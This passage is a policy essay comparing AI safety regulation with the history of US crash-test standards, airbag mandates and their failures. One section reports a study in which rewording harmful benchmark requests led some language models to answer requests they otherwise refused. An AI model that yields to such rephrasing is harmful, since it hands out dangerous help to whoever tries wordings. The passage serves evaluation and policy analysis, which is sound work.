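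NHTSA researchers later used animal experiments and computer models of the brain to develop the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC), a measure of rotation. HIC does not measure rotation, so one would expect BrIC to be an improvement. In *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk in IIHS Frontal Crash Tests*, Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues checked both measures for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing body. They compared 138 tests with real, police-reported crashes of similar or greater severity.

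In crashes where about 40 per cent of the car's front took the blow, 1.2 per cent of drivers had serious head injuries, while HIC predicted 4.1 per cent on average and BrIC 27 per cent. In crashes where only the outer edge of the front struck something, 4.6 per cent of drivers had such injuries, while HIC predicted 2.5 per cent and BrIC 32 per cent. HIC wrongly ranked the first kind of crash as more dangerous, but its estimates were far closer than BrIC's. The real-world rates are rough because they rest on only 17 seriously injured drivers, but that uncertainty is hardly large enough to explain BrIC's overestimates.

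The Wayne State researchers studied heads rather than cars, so a regulator can apply the resulting score to a petrol car or an electric one, with or without an airbag. A performance standard can therefore be written before a winning design emerges, but only after somebody has worked out, at least roughly, how a measurable quantity relates to the harm. For head injuries, nobody had done that until around 1960.

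### Whether AI tests can do the same work

Developers commonly test the safety of AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or requests with a method for scoring the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers wrongly treat benchmarks as crash tests. If a car protects its occupants at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to do so at lower speeds, because they know that speed, deceleration and construction determine the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of what determines a language model's answer, so a good score on one set of requests doesn't guarantee that the model will handle other requests safely.

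To show how much small changes matter, they took 160 dangerous requests from a benchmark called AIR-Bench, where the safe response is to refuse. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing the formatting and the wording of the instructions but not the harmful content. They gave the requests to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points across the versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20. Some models refused a request in one form and answered it in another that differed by a few characters.

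These were fairly small, openly available models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures do not show how sensitive the leading systems of 2026 are to wording. A regulator could also respond to this result by requiring tests with many wordings and counting the worst score. That would make the benchmark a better measure, but the stronger part of the argument would still hold, because the benchmark would not set a limit on what happens with requests nobody has tried.

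The comparison overstates how much crash tests rest on theory. Standard 208 requires a car to pass its belted test at any speed up to 30 miles an hour, rather than relying on theory to cover the lower speeds. HIC has little theory behind it, and its rival with the more elaborate model of the brain made worse predictions. Engineers trust crash tests partly because of physics and partly because people have spent decades comparing dummies with injured drivers.

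AI could have that second kind of support too. Researchers could check whether models that score better on a benchmark later cause fewer recorded harms, much as Mueller and colleagues did for cars. This would be harder for AI because the car crash records covered nine years and several generations of broadly similar vehicles, whereas developers may replace an AI model within months.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify uses of AI instead of models. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis or legal decisions, a human would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. In lower-risk uses, such as summarizing documents, users would get warnings. A regulator could do this without understanding the model, but would need to know which uses are dangerous and how to keep the human from approving everything automatically. Stanovsky and colleagues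 acknowledge the problem of automatic approval and leave it to further research.

### Naming the outcome

Tegmark does not want the law to describe the AI or its uses. In his debate with Ball, he defended a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Ball objected that a statute would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover systems people want, such as one that solves the great open problems of mathematics without threatening anyone.

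Tegmark replied that the law need only list the outcomes society won't accept, such as a system that teaches terrorists to make biological weapons or one that its makers cannot control. A company would then have to convince independent experts, by any method it chose, that its system would not lead to those outcomes. This combines a duty not to cause the listed harms with a duty to prove in advance that the system won't cause them.

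Tegmark's model was drug approval, and his example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed upwards of 10,000 babies worldwide. Tegmark wrongly said it harmed more than 100,000 in America, where very few were affected because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The true story supports his argument better. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first held the drug back, and no rule mentioned them. She could hold it back because the law required the company to prove the drug was safe, and the company couldn't.

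Ball replied, as he had about turbines, that regulators certify components and company procedures and seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Tegmark agreed that aviation works this way but thought the procedures support a broader claim, such as how many hours an aeroplane flies between failures. He added that the builder of a nuclear reactor must show by calculation that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years, but may otherwise choose any design. Ball thought builders have this freedom in principle, but that in practice official guidance steers companies towards some technologies and away from others.

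The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seemed in the debate. Engineers calculate a figure like one in 10,000 years by listing the ways pumps, valves and power supplies can fail, estimating how often each failure happens, and combining the estimates. Without data on the parts, they can't produce a credible figure for the whole system. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a pump with a known failure rate, so a developer required to prove that its system is controllable might have no convincing evidence to submit.

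Tegmark would take that as a reason not to build the system yet. Ball sees it as a licensing regime that could block useful technology, and he expects political pressure to expand the list of forbidden outcomes until it includes job losses. Here they disagree mostly about who should bear the burden of ignorance, and legal wording can't settle that.

Ball also pointed out that requiring proof involves assumptions. FDA trials measure average effects across many patients because the system dates from a time when doctors thought a disease was much the same in everyone. He thinks these trials are a poor fit for modern treatments when each patient's cancer is different, and that the people who run them have an interest in keeping them. This is the same kind of problem as the brake pedal, but much harder to fix. Still, he said he could be open to having AI developers give guarantees about empirical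 evaluations of their models, depending on the details.

### Managing risks nobody can list

When a regulator can specify neither a design nor a convincing test, the natural choice is a process standard. Aviation has a developed version called a safety management system, in which an airline looks for hazards in its own operations, records them, makes someone responsible for each and checks whether the remedy worked. American airlines have had to run one since 2018.

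Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, proposes an "AI Safety Management System" built around continuous evaluation of systems in use. He argues against relying on tests before release because an AI agent may later work with tools that did not exist when it was certified. Tests would remain as a baseline, but independent assessors would continue to monitor the system's behavior. Obligations would grow with the system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

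Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also chairs several AI companies, including Arena, which evaluates models, so he has an interest in lighter rules before release and more assessment after it. His argument doesn't depend on that interest, and it has some support from the history of the car, since a duty on carmakers to investigate deaths in their cars could have exposed the second collision much earlier.

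But a company can only learn this way from harms that show up and leave time for a correction, and the harms that most worry Tegmark might do neither. Stoica would also restrict what regulators could do with the findings. He wants anything that is illegal for a human to remain illegal when an AI does it or enables it, and he wants regulation to go no further. Fitting a hard steel dashboard was legal in 1935, so a regulator under the same restriction could not have required a softer one, however good its evidence.

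## The airbag rule: requiring a device before carmakers had one ready

When Standard 208 took effect in 1968, it required only seat belts, which most Americans didn't wear. Albaum cites estimates from the time that 15 to 20 per cent of people used their lap belts. William Haddon, the physician who became NHTSA's first head, pointed out that public health officials had long protected people without needing their cooperation, by pasteurizing milk and chlorinating water. He wanted a passive restraint that would work the same way, and he thought the airbag was extremely promising.

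In 1969 the agency proposed to require passive restraints from January 1972, but they did not become mandatory in every new car until September 1989. Engineering accounts for part of that delay of more than seventeen years, and politics and lawsuits account for much of the rest.

### How an airbag works

An airbag system consists of a crash sensor, a source of gas and a folded fabric bag with vents. When the car slows far more sharply than braking alone could cause, the sensor closes a circuit that sets off the gas source. Early designs released gas from a high-pressure bottle. Later ones burned pellets, usually of sodium azide, to produce nitrogen. The gas fills the bag, then escapes through the vents as the occupant sinks in, because a sealed bag would throw the occupant backwards.

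An airbag has very little time to work. If a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and slows at a constant 15 g, an unbelted driver moves forward inside it by ½*at*² in time *t*, where *a* is 147 metres per second squared. That gives 12 centimetres after 40 milliseconds and 26 after 60, by which time the driver has nearly reached the steering wheel. The bag needs some of that space to inflate, so it has to be full by about 40 milliseconds, the figure Ford's engineers were using in 1957. In 1968 engineers from Ford's partner Eaton, Yale and Towne, a parts supplier, estimated that the sensor could take up to 20 of those milliseconds. The problem is harder in a small car, which has less metal to crumple and seats its occupants closer to the dashboard.

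Airbags also have limits that belts do not. Nishida (1996) explains in *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations* that a bag inflates only in frontal or nearly frontal crashes at least as severe as hitting a barrier at about 12 miles an hour. It inflates only once, so it gives no protection if the car then hits something else.

By 1969 engineers could inflate an airbag fast enough on a test sled, but they had no crash sensor they trusted in mass production, and they didn't know how to place one in cars of different shapes. Ford had worked only on bags for the front passenger in a standard-size car, and assumed that the passenger would wear a lap belt. Bags for the driver, which had to fit into the steering wheel, were less advanced, and hardly anyone had worked on side crashes or rollovers.

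No one knew how to protect people who were sitting in the wrong place, either. General Motors told a public meeting in August 1969 that a dummy of a six-year-old had been leaning on the instrument panel when an inflating bag threw it back with lethal force. A small unbelted female dummy had slid under a bag. Outside the same meeting, Ford's chief body engineer pressed the button to demonstrate an airbag, but nothing happened.

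Airbag noise had been a widespread concern the year before, but by then it seemed less serious. Ninety-one people had sat in a Rambler while an oversized bag inflated, and none suffered pain or damage to the eardrums.

### From a patent to a deadline

In August 1952, John Hetrick applied for a patent on a cushion that inflates in response to "sudden slowing of the forward motion" of the car. The idea was right, but nobody then had a way to inflate a cushion in time. Serious development began around 1964, much of it by suppliers. In 1967, researchers reported that baboons behind bags inflated in advance had survived sled stops as hard as 57 g, while a 40 g stop was fatal in an experimental harness. In January 1968, after 42 hard sled tests and one barrier crash, a spokesman for Eaton hoped to have a system ready in three or four years, but Ford's spokesman thought ten years more likely.

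NHTSA's plans followed the supplier's timetable. Its July 1969 notice was titled "Inflatable Occupant Restraint Systems", which named a device even though the agency was supposed to write performance standards. The text did allow other passive systems that protected people equally well. The May 1970 proposal instead required cars to keep injuries to dummies in every seat within set limits when hitting a wall at 30 miles an hour, with no action by the occupants. By January 1973, cars would also have to pass side-impact and rollover tests. Douglas Toms, who now ran the agency, called delay beyond the earliest practicable date "unconscionable".

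The final rule of November 1970 gave carmakers until July 1973 to meet its requirements for the front seats, and another year to meet those for the rear seats and rollovers. It no longer required seat belts. Toms had argued that if an airbag worked only with a belt, it would do little for the 80 per cent of people who did not buckle up.

General Motors was close to the agency's position on frontal crashes. In June 1970 it had offered to put airbags in 150,000 cars of the 1973 model year and in all its cars by the autumn of 1974, about fifteen months after the date the agency eventually chose. But it also wanted the agency to drop the rollover test, and Eaton advised concentrating on frontal crashes, which killed the most people. They were right to want a narrower rule. The frontal requirement was difficult but nearly achievable, whereas nobody had an established way to meet the side and rollover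 requirements, and NHTSA later gave up most of them.

### Why the deadline kept moving

| Decision | Deadline for the first cars | Technical reason for the change | Political or legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1971: delay | August 1975 | Makers could not equip every model by 1973 | President Nixon wanted the rule stopped |
| December 1972: *Chrysler* ruling | On hold until there was a better dummy | The dummy gave inconsistent results | The 1966 Act demanded objective tests |
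| March 1974: new proposal, never made final | September 1976 | Small cars and rollovers remained difficult | Public anger at the ignition interlock |
| December 1976: Coleman's decision | None | None, since Coleman accepted that airbags worked | Fear that the public would reject them |
| June 1977: Adams's rule | September 1981 | Time for design and tooling | Possibly Adams's plans to run for the Senate |
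| April 1981: delay | September 1982 | None of substance | Relief for a car industry in recession |
| October 1981: rescission | None | Doubt that people would use automatic belts | The Reagan administration's deregulation |
| July 1984: Dole's rule | September 1986 | Time to build up production | The Supreme Court had ordered a new look |

The delay of 1971 began on 27 April, when Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, met Nixon in the Oval Office. In the meeting, which the White House taped, Iacocca complained about the cost of safety rules, particularly airbags, and Nixon said he would see what he could do. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, testified in 1994 that Nixon later told him to have the transportation secretary, John Volpe, stop the airbag regulations. Volpe objected strenuously and saved a weaker version of the rule.

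There was also an engineering case for more time. In August 1971 a White House aide reported to Nixon that the heads of the three largest carmakers considered the airbag the most promising passive restraint but agreed that the technology to manufacture it did not yet exist. Edward Cole, the president of General Motors and the airbag's strongest supporter in the industry, thought it might exist by mid-1974. A deadline of August 1975 therefore gave the most willing carmaker about as much time as it needed. But Nixon had decided against compulsory airbags before anyone had worked that out, and NHTSA told the public only that carmakers faced severe financial hardship.

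### The court and the dummy

Every American carmaker except General Motors, along with several foreign ones, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. They argued that the 1966 Act did not let the agency demand technology that still had to be developed. The court rejected this argument in December 1972, in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*. It held that the agency could issue car safety standards that "require the development of new technology", a practice known as technology forcing. It also considered the airbag's known faults either fixed or actively being fixed.

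The carmakers won on a narrower point. The Act required objective standards, and two of the three judges found that NHTSA had specified its crash dummy too loosely for tests to be repeatable. The dummy's neck was not flexible enough, and NHTSA had set no specific criteria for building the head. The majority would therefore let the agency require a device that was still being developed, but only if it had adequately specified the dummy used to test it. The third judge, William Miller, thought manufacturers could work out the exact measurements as they developed the technology.

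NHTSA solved this problem within eight months by adopting the Hybrid II, a dummy that General Motors had helped to develop. But General Motors, which had planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year, reduced that number to 50,000 and blamed the cut on the late ruling about the dummy.

### The interlock

Under the 1971 delay, carmakers could avoid passive restraints for two model years by fitting an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Ford had repeatedly promoted the idea. NHTSA adopted it without any research on whether it would work. General Motors and Chrysler asked the agency to drop it because they expected it to be unreliable.

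The interlock got more people to wear belts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed city drivers and found that 44 per cent of those in interlock cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 per cent in cars that had only a warning buzzer and light. But drivers hated it. Newspapers ran stories about stranded motorists, and mechanics helped owners disconnect the system. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement, and a ban became law in October. The same law gave Congress 60 days to reject any future rule that required a restraint other than a belt.

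Carmakers had welcomed a device as a way to delay airbags, and its failure hurt the airbag's supporters. Comparing the two was unfair, because an airbag requires nothing of a driver until the car crashes, but the comparison still made regulators nervous for the next ten years.

### The airbag cars of the 1970s

A small number of Americans were already driving with airbags. Ford built 831 Mercurys with a passenger airbag for the 1972 model year, and General Motors built 1,000 Chevrolets for 1973 with airbags and no seat belts. Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, bought some of each for its own fleet and had belts put into the Chevrolets. From 1974 to 1976 General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars. It could build 100,000 a year but sold 10,243 in all.

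By April 1976 NHTSA knew of 89 crashes or other events in which an airbag had inflated. Four involved deaths, including that of an unrestrained infant lying on the front seat, and 20 involved moderate or severe injuries. Charles Kahane, an analyst at the agency, calculated that four deaths were more than one would expect if airbags were as effective as the agency believed. A year later the agency estimated that people in airbag cars would have suffered 91 injuries of at least moderate severity without the bags. They had suffered 38, which is 58 per cent fewer, but the numbers were too small for the reduction to be statistically significant.

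These cars would have taken a very long time to produce enough evidence. General Motors had counted 44 inflations in 11,000 car-years of driving by May 1975, or one for every 250 years a car was on the road. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 cars would need 25 years to produce a thousand inflations. The agency needed a large fleet to get good evidence, but carmakers said they would not build one until that evidence existed.

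The poor sales are also hard to interpret. General Motors offered the airbags only on large cars, which few people wanted after the 1973 oil embargo. Albert Karr of the Wall Street Journal met resistance when he tried to buy a car with airbags, and he reported that General Motors and its dealers had discouraged sales. Cole, by then retired, said "No" when asked whether the company had created a desire for the airbag. But consultants who later studied the episode for NHTSA found no lack of commitment at General Motors and attributed the low sales to unenthusiastic dealers and worried customers.

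In December 1976 William Coleman, who had become transportation secretary in 1975, announced that airbags worked and that carmakers could produce them at a reasonable cost, but he declined to require them. He thought most Americans would reject them and that Congress would then overturn the rule after carmakers had spent heavily on it. He persuaded the companies to run a large trial instead. General Motors agreed to have capacity for 300,000 airbag cars over two model years, and Ford agreed to build 140,000.

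Coleman wanted the trial more to win over the public than to collect data, but it would have done both. At the 1970s rate, airbags in 440,000 cars would have inflated more than 1,700 times a year. However, the agreements let carmakers withdraw if the department reopened the rule, and the next administration did so in March 1977.

### Automatic belts

The new secretary, Brock Adams, doubted that the law let him refuse a safety standard because buyers might resist it. His rule of June 1977 required large cars to comply by September 1981 and the smallest by September 1983. Joan Claybrook, his head of NHTSA, had wanted to start a year earlier. She later said that Adams's staff worried about the rule taking effect while he was running for the Senate, although other senior officials thought manufacturers needed the extra year. Attempts in Congress to reject the rule failed, and an appeals court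 upheld it in 1979.

By then carmakers had found another way to comply. Volkswagen was selling a small car, the Rabbit, with a shoulder belt that moved into place across the occupant when the door closed. This passive restraint cost far less than an airbag, and NHTSA found 81 per cent of Rabbit drivers wearing it when only 13 per cent of all drivers wore belts. Most American makers, though, planned belts that an owner could easily detach and leave off for good. In 1977 the agency had expected 62 per cent of new cars to have airbags under the rule, but by 1981 it expected only 1 per cent to have them.

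The rule let carmakers choose how to comply, and they chose a device that could pass the laboratory test but hang unused in the car. The state of airbag technology did not force that choice. Airbags for small cars were still difficult, but General Motors and Ford also cancelled plans to offer airbags in large cars, citing poor sales and rising costs.

Raymond Peck, President Reagan's appointee to run NHTSA, used the detachable belts as his reason for rescinding the rule in October 1981. He argued that nobody could predict how many people would leave them fastened, and that the requirement would cost about $1 billion a year. He insisted that he favoured airbags, and he flew to Germany to urge Mercedes-Benz to sell them in America. Senior members of his staff told Albaum that they had opposed rescinding the rule.

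The insurance company State Farm sued, and in June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices found the rescission arbitrary. They reasoned that if detachable belts were the weakness in the standard, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, which it had not done. Justice Byron White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

By five votes to four, the Court also found that Peck had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a belt that is already fastened stays fastened until somebody undoes it. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency had changed its mind partly because a new president had been elected, and saw nothing improper in that as long as it stayed within the limits set by Congress. The Court sent the question back to the department without ordering airbags, and required better reasons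 for whatever the department did next.

### Dole's rule and the law of 1991

Elizabeth Dole, who became transportation secretary in 1983, issued her rule in July 1984. It required passive restraints in the front seats of 10 per cent of cars in the 1987 model year, 25 per cent in 1988, 40 per cent in 1989 and all of them from September 1989. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed seat belt laws that met her conditions.

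This gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for belt laws, which state legislatures had been refusing to pass for more than a decade. New York passed one in 1984 and many states followed. Too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the requirement for passive restraints survived alongside them. The political compromise also had a sound technical basis. In the early 1970s, Australian states' belt laws had raised belt use in cities to around 75 per cent, and American engineers had long known that belts protect people in rollovers and repeated impacts, where airbags do little.

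The rule still allowed automatic belts, and about 27 million new cars had them between 1987 and 1994. To encourage airbags, the standard let carmakers fit an ordinary belt for the front passenger until September 1993 if the driver had an airbag. According to Nishida, 35 per cent of cars newly registered in 1994 had an airbag for the driver only and 49 per cent had two. The share with automatic belts had fallen to about 16 per cent.

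By then Congress had ended the choice. The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 required an "inflatable restraint" for the driver and front passenger in nearly all cars made from September 1996 and in all cars made from September 1997. NHTSA defined the term as "an air bag that is activated in a crash". After two decades of performance standards, American law now required a specific device, which buyers and carmakers were already settling on.

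### Whether the rule sped up the airbag

Broadly, carmakers worked harder on airbags when they expected the rule to take effect and eased off when they did not, which suggests that the rule drove the work. In 1969 Ford and Eaton led the field, and by the following May General Motors was presenting designs for every seat. After the interlock gave carmakers a way to avoid installing airbags, Albaum finds little evidence that they did much to develop them for several years. When Peck rescinded the rule in 1981, carmakers began dismantling their passive restraint programmes within hours.

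The suppliers depended on the rule even more. By 1975 all the potential suppliers had stopped preparing for production, and Allied Chemical said it would not start on any meaningful scale unless a federal mandate brought in large orders. Eaton and Allied had left the business by the end of 1978. A deadline that kept moving may have hurt these companies more than no deadline, because it led them to spend money on a market that did not appear.

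Price estimates had the same problem. In 1977 the government estimated that front airbags would add $112 to the price of a car, while General Motors said $193 and Ford said $235. Four years later General Motors quoted $1,100 for a device it expected to sell in small numbers. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, shows that costs fell sharply once production grew. Carmakers' forecasts had tended to be too high, sometimes because the companies deliberately assumed small volumes, and forecasts by the government and campaigners were often too low. A rule can guarantee the volume needed to bring costs down, which a single carmaker testing the market cannot do.

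One account credits buyers with the spread of airbags. No rule before 1991 required an airbag, and makers could comply more cheaply with automatic belts, which in their simplest form added about $40 to the cost of a car, while a pair of airbags cost several hundred dollars. On this account, airbags prevailed over automatic belts because customers believed they were safer. General Motors had early evidence of this from a 1979 survey of 195 owners of its large cars, in which 70 per cent preferred airbags at $360 to automatic belts at $80 to $150. Abeles finds that Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler improved their reputations by adopting airbags early. By 1990 Chrysler had made a driver's airbag standard in all its American-built cars under Lee Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags in 1971.

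Airbags also spread quickly in Europe, where governments did not require them. Albaum attributes this to demand that arose from good experience with airbags in the United States, so the European spread is not independent evidence of what would have happened without an American rule. Similarly, Mercedes-Benz announced airbags for its American cars in January 1983, when no passive restraint rule was in force, but it had prepared to fit them across its range to meet Adams's earlier rule.

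Albaum sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags, and he says he is not neutral. But he gives buyers a good deal of credit, and judging by the figures, neither buyer demand nor regulation would probably have been enough by itself. General Motors sold about 10,000 airbag cars when it left the choice to buyers in the 1970s. In 1977 the government let carmakers choose which device to install, and they planned belts for 99 per cent of their cars. Dole's rule worked because it required every carmaker to offer an automatic device, and buyers then showed which one they preferred.

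The rule probably brought airbags into ordinary cars some years earlier than buyer demand alone would have, though nobody can say how many. But it failed to get them installed by its deadline, as no carmaker equipped its whole range with them in the 1970s. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, argue that deferring to the industry's timetable over airbags may well have led to more deaths. This is plausible for the years after 1977 but much less clear for 1973, when the rule would have allowed cars without belts and engineers had only begun to deal with the danger to children.

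### The catalytic converter

Congress had forced carmakers to develop new technology more directly through pollution controls, which Henry Ford II complained about at the start of the 1971 meeting with Nixon. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set requirements that no car on sale could meet. Carmakers had to cut the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 per cent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later.

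Most carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe with a coating of platinum or palladium. Leftover hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn on the coating to form water and carbon dioxide. Lead in petrol ruins the coating, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to make filling stations sell unleaded fuel.

These deadlines slipped too. After a court told it to reconsider, the EPA granted a year's extension in 1973, and Congress later allowed several more. The original limit for hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981, while Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. But the EPA set interim limits for 1975 that were strict enough that carmakers fitted converters to most new American cars that year, less than five years after the Act. By comparison, passive restraints took twenty years from the first proposal to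 reach every new car.

The technology partly explains the difference. A laboratory can measure exhaust gas without a crash dummy or a theory of how much force a skull can stand. A catalytic converter also works whether or not the driver cares about it, and carmakers had no equivalent of the detachable belt, which could pass the test and then do nothing on the road. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter, but it did so with a cleaner engine.

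The rest of the difference is legal. Congress had written the 90 per cent cuts into the statute, so carmakers who wanted a weaker target had to win votes in both houses. The airbag deadline was an agency's regulation, and Nixon could get it delayed by sending two aides to see the secretary of transportation.

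## What airbags did on the road, and what the rule had got wrong

By the mid-1990s Americans were driving tens of millions of vehicles with airbags, enough for researchers to check how well they worked. Airbags saved many lives, but far fewer each year than regulators had predicted. They also killed almost 300 people, most of them children, in minor or moderate crashes that are not normally fatal.

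### Forecasts and results

When William Coleman declined to require airbags in 1976, he estimated that they would probably save more than 12,000 lives a year if every car had them. Later estimates for passive restraints ranged from 6,000 to 9,000. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), which supported Elizabeth Dole's rule, forecast that airbags across the front seat would save 4,410 to 8,960 lives a year if 12.5 per cent of people also wore a lap belt.

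NHTSA estimates how many lives airbags have saved by comparing death rates with and without them. Its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) put the total at 28,244 by the start of 2009, and *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives the agency's figure as of 2017 as 50,457. The increase between those dates works out to roughly 2,500 to 2,800 lives a year. That rate is well below the range forecast in 1984, even though the count includes vans and pickup trucks and the forecast covered only cars.

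| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved a year | Over 12,000 (1976); 4,410 to 8,960 (1984) | About 2,500 to 2,800 (2009 to 2017) |
| Cut in the risk of death | 20 to 40 per cent for people without belts (1984) | 11 per cent for drivers, belted or not |
| Seat belt use | 12.5 per cent (1984) | 86 per cent (2012) |
| Price of front airbags in 2002 dollars | About $330 (1977); about $550 (1984) | $417 in a Ford and $610 in an Acura, belts included (1992) |

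The figure of 11 per cent comes from NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). Airbags did much better in purely frontal crashes, where they cut drivers' risk of death by 31 per cent, but many fatal crashes are rollovers or side impacts. The figure for belt use comes from Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015).

Belt use affects the forecast so strongly because a belt prevents most of the deaths an airbag would prevent. Suppose 100 people are in the front seats of cars, in crashes that would kill all of them without protection. At the midpoints of NHTSA's 1984 ranges, an airbag alone would save 30 of them, a lap and shoulder belt would save 45, and the two together would save 50. The airbag therefore saves only 5 more people if everyone wears a belt. If 12.5 of the 100 wear belts, airbags save about 27 more people, and if 86 wear them, airbags save 8 or 9 more.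 The real drop in lives saved by airbags is smaller, because people who don't wear belts are over-represented in fatal crashes, but it would have been large even if the airbag had worked as the agency expected.

Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, checked the 1984 analysis. The 1984 model became invalid when they put 1997 values into it. When they put the 1984 values into a published 1997 cost-effectiveness model, airbags looked more cost-effective than they did with real crash data and measured costs. They found that the 1984 analysts had made three main errors: overestimating how well airbags work, overestimating how many people would be hurt without them, and underestimating how many people would wear belts. Even after correcting for these errors, they considered airbags a reasonable investment.

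The forecast of 12.5 per cent belt use was wrong partly because of the rule itself. It was realistic in 1984, when surveys found about 14 per cent of drivers wearing belts. But Dole's rule encouraged states to pass belt laws, which raised belt use and made the airbag less valuable than the agency had calculated.

Abeles concludes that NHTSA's forecasts were further off on the benefits of airbags than on their cost, although carmakers and critics of regulation had argued mostly about cost in the 1970s. The $112 that the government quoted in 1977 is about $330 in 2002 prices, and the $320 it quoted in 1984 is about $550. Engineers later took airbag systems apart, priced the components, and reached similar figures for cars with two front airbags.

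### How an airbag could kill

An airbag protects people who reach it after it has filled and begun to let gas out. Someone touching the cover when the bag fires is hit by it as it inflates. In 1993 models, the front of a driver's airbag reached an average of about 150 miles an hour.

The first driver killed by an airbag in the United States was a doctor in one of General Motors' airbag cars of the 1970s, who apparently fell asleep on the way home from a late shift and hit a tree. The company's researchers worked out that he had been slumped against the steering wheel. They then fired airbags at a block that stood in for a human torso. The peak force was 4.2 kilonewtons when the block was 18 centimetres away, but 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes, when it rested against the airbag's cover. The block kept the cover from opening, so pressure built up behind the cover until it bulged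 out and struck the block.

People who sit close to the bag without touching it face a different injury. The bag leaves its housing but unfolds under the chin or around the face, and the tightening fabric wrenches the head away from the neck. Short drivers are most at risk because they have to sit near the wheel to reach the pedals.

On the passenger side, most of the victims were children. A rear-facing infant seat in the front of the car puts the baby's head close to the airbag cover. NHTSA's list of cases includes a five-month-old girl in California who died in September 1995 in a correctly belted infant seat. The crash changed the car's speed by less than 10 miles an hour. The older children who died were usually unbelted or wrongly belted, and slid forward against the dashboard when the driver braked.

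The Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags* (1998), a critical comment from a free-market institute at George Mason University, reports that NHTSA had counted 105 airbag deaths by 1 June 1998. Sixty-one were children, including 13 infants in rear-facing seats. Another 40 were drivers and 4 were adult passengers. NHTSA's later tables show that airbags had already killed 126 people by the end of 1997. The earlier count was lower because investigators took time to confirm cases.

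The toll reached 296 by January 2009. The dead were 191 children, 29 of them in rear-facing seats, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of the drivers, 58 had not been wearing belts and 27 had been.

Airbags saved 28,244 lives and caused 296 deaths, or about one death for every 95 lives saved. The ratio differed greatly between the two front seats. NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 driver airbags had saved 1,500 people, while investigators had found 19 drivers killed by them. Passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32, of whom 31 were children. Children under ten were about a third more likely to die in a frontal crash if they had an airbag in front of them.

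### A test with one unbelted man

Carmakers certified these airbags by running a car into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in the front seat. Because the dummy wore no belt, the airbag had to stop a heavy body almost by itself, which required a large bag and a powerful inflator. As a result, according to the Mercatus Center, a bag with enough force to protect an unbelted man can kill a smaller person who is close to it.

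Engineers who assumed that people would wear belts could design a different airbag. In the design Mercedes-Benz described in 1979, the belt held the body and the airbag mainly cushioned the head. A carmaker could sell that combination in America only if the airbag also passed the crash test with the belt undone.

The barrier crash was also far more violent than most crashes in which airbags go off. In about 72 per cent of frontal crashes in which the car had to be towed away, its speed changed by less than 15 miles an hour, and in only about 3 per cent did it change by more than 30. Half of the drivers killed by airbags were in crashes of 13 miles an hour or less. The test did not measure what the bag did to a child, a small woman or anyone sitting too close, so a carmaker could pass it with an airbag that would kill any of them.

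Still, the test did not determine every feature of the airbag. General Motors' passenger airbag of 1974 inflated in two stages, gently at about 12 miles an hour and fully only at about 18. Carmakers could have used something similar in the early 1990s and still passed the test. They could also have set the bag deeper in the steering wheel, folded it differently or held it back with internal straps, as they later did. For someone pressed against the cover, the amount of gas mattered little. In General Motors' experiments, even an inflator too weak to protect a properly seated driver could cause severe injuries.

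### Three repairs

NHTSA first tried to change where people sat. It had warned parents about rear-facing seats and airbags in 1991, two years before investigators confirmed the first death of a child in the new generation of cars, but few parents seem to have noticed. After more warnings in 1995, the agency joined carmakers, insurers and safety groups in a national campaign in January 1996, for which the partners pledged almost $10 million.

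John Ulczycki of the National Safety Council, who ran the campaign, cites surveys in NHTSA's 2010 review. In 1996, 78 per cent of parents thought a child of eight or younger could safely ride in front of a passenger airbag. By 2002, only 18 per cent did. The share who said they carried infants in the front seat fell from 16 per cent to 1 per cent in four years.

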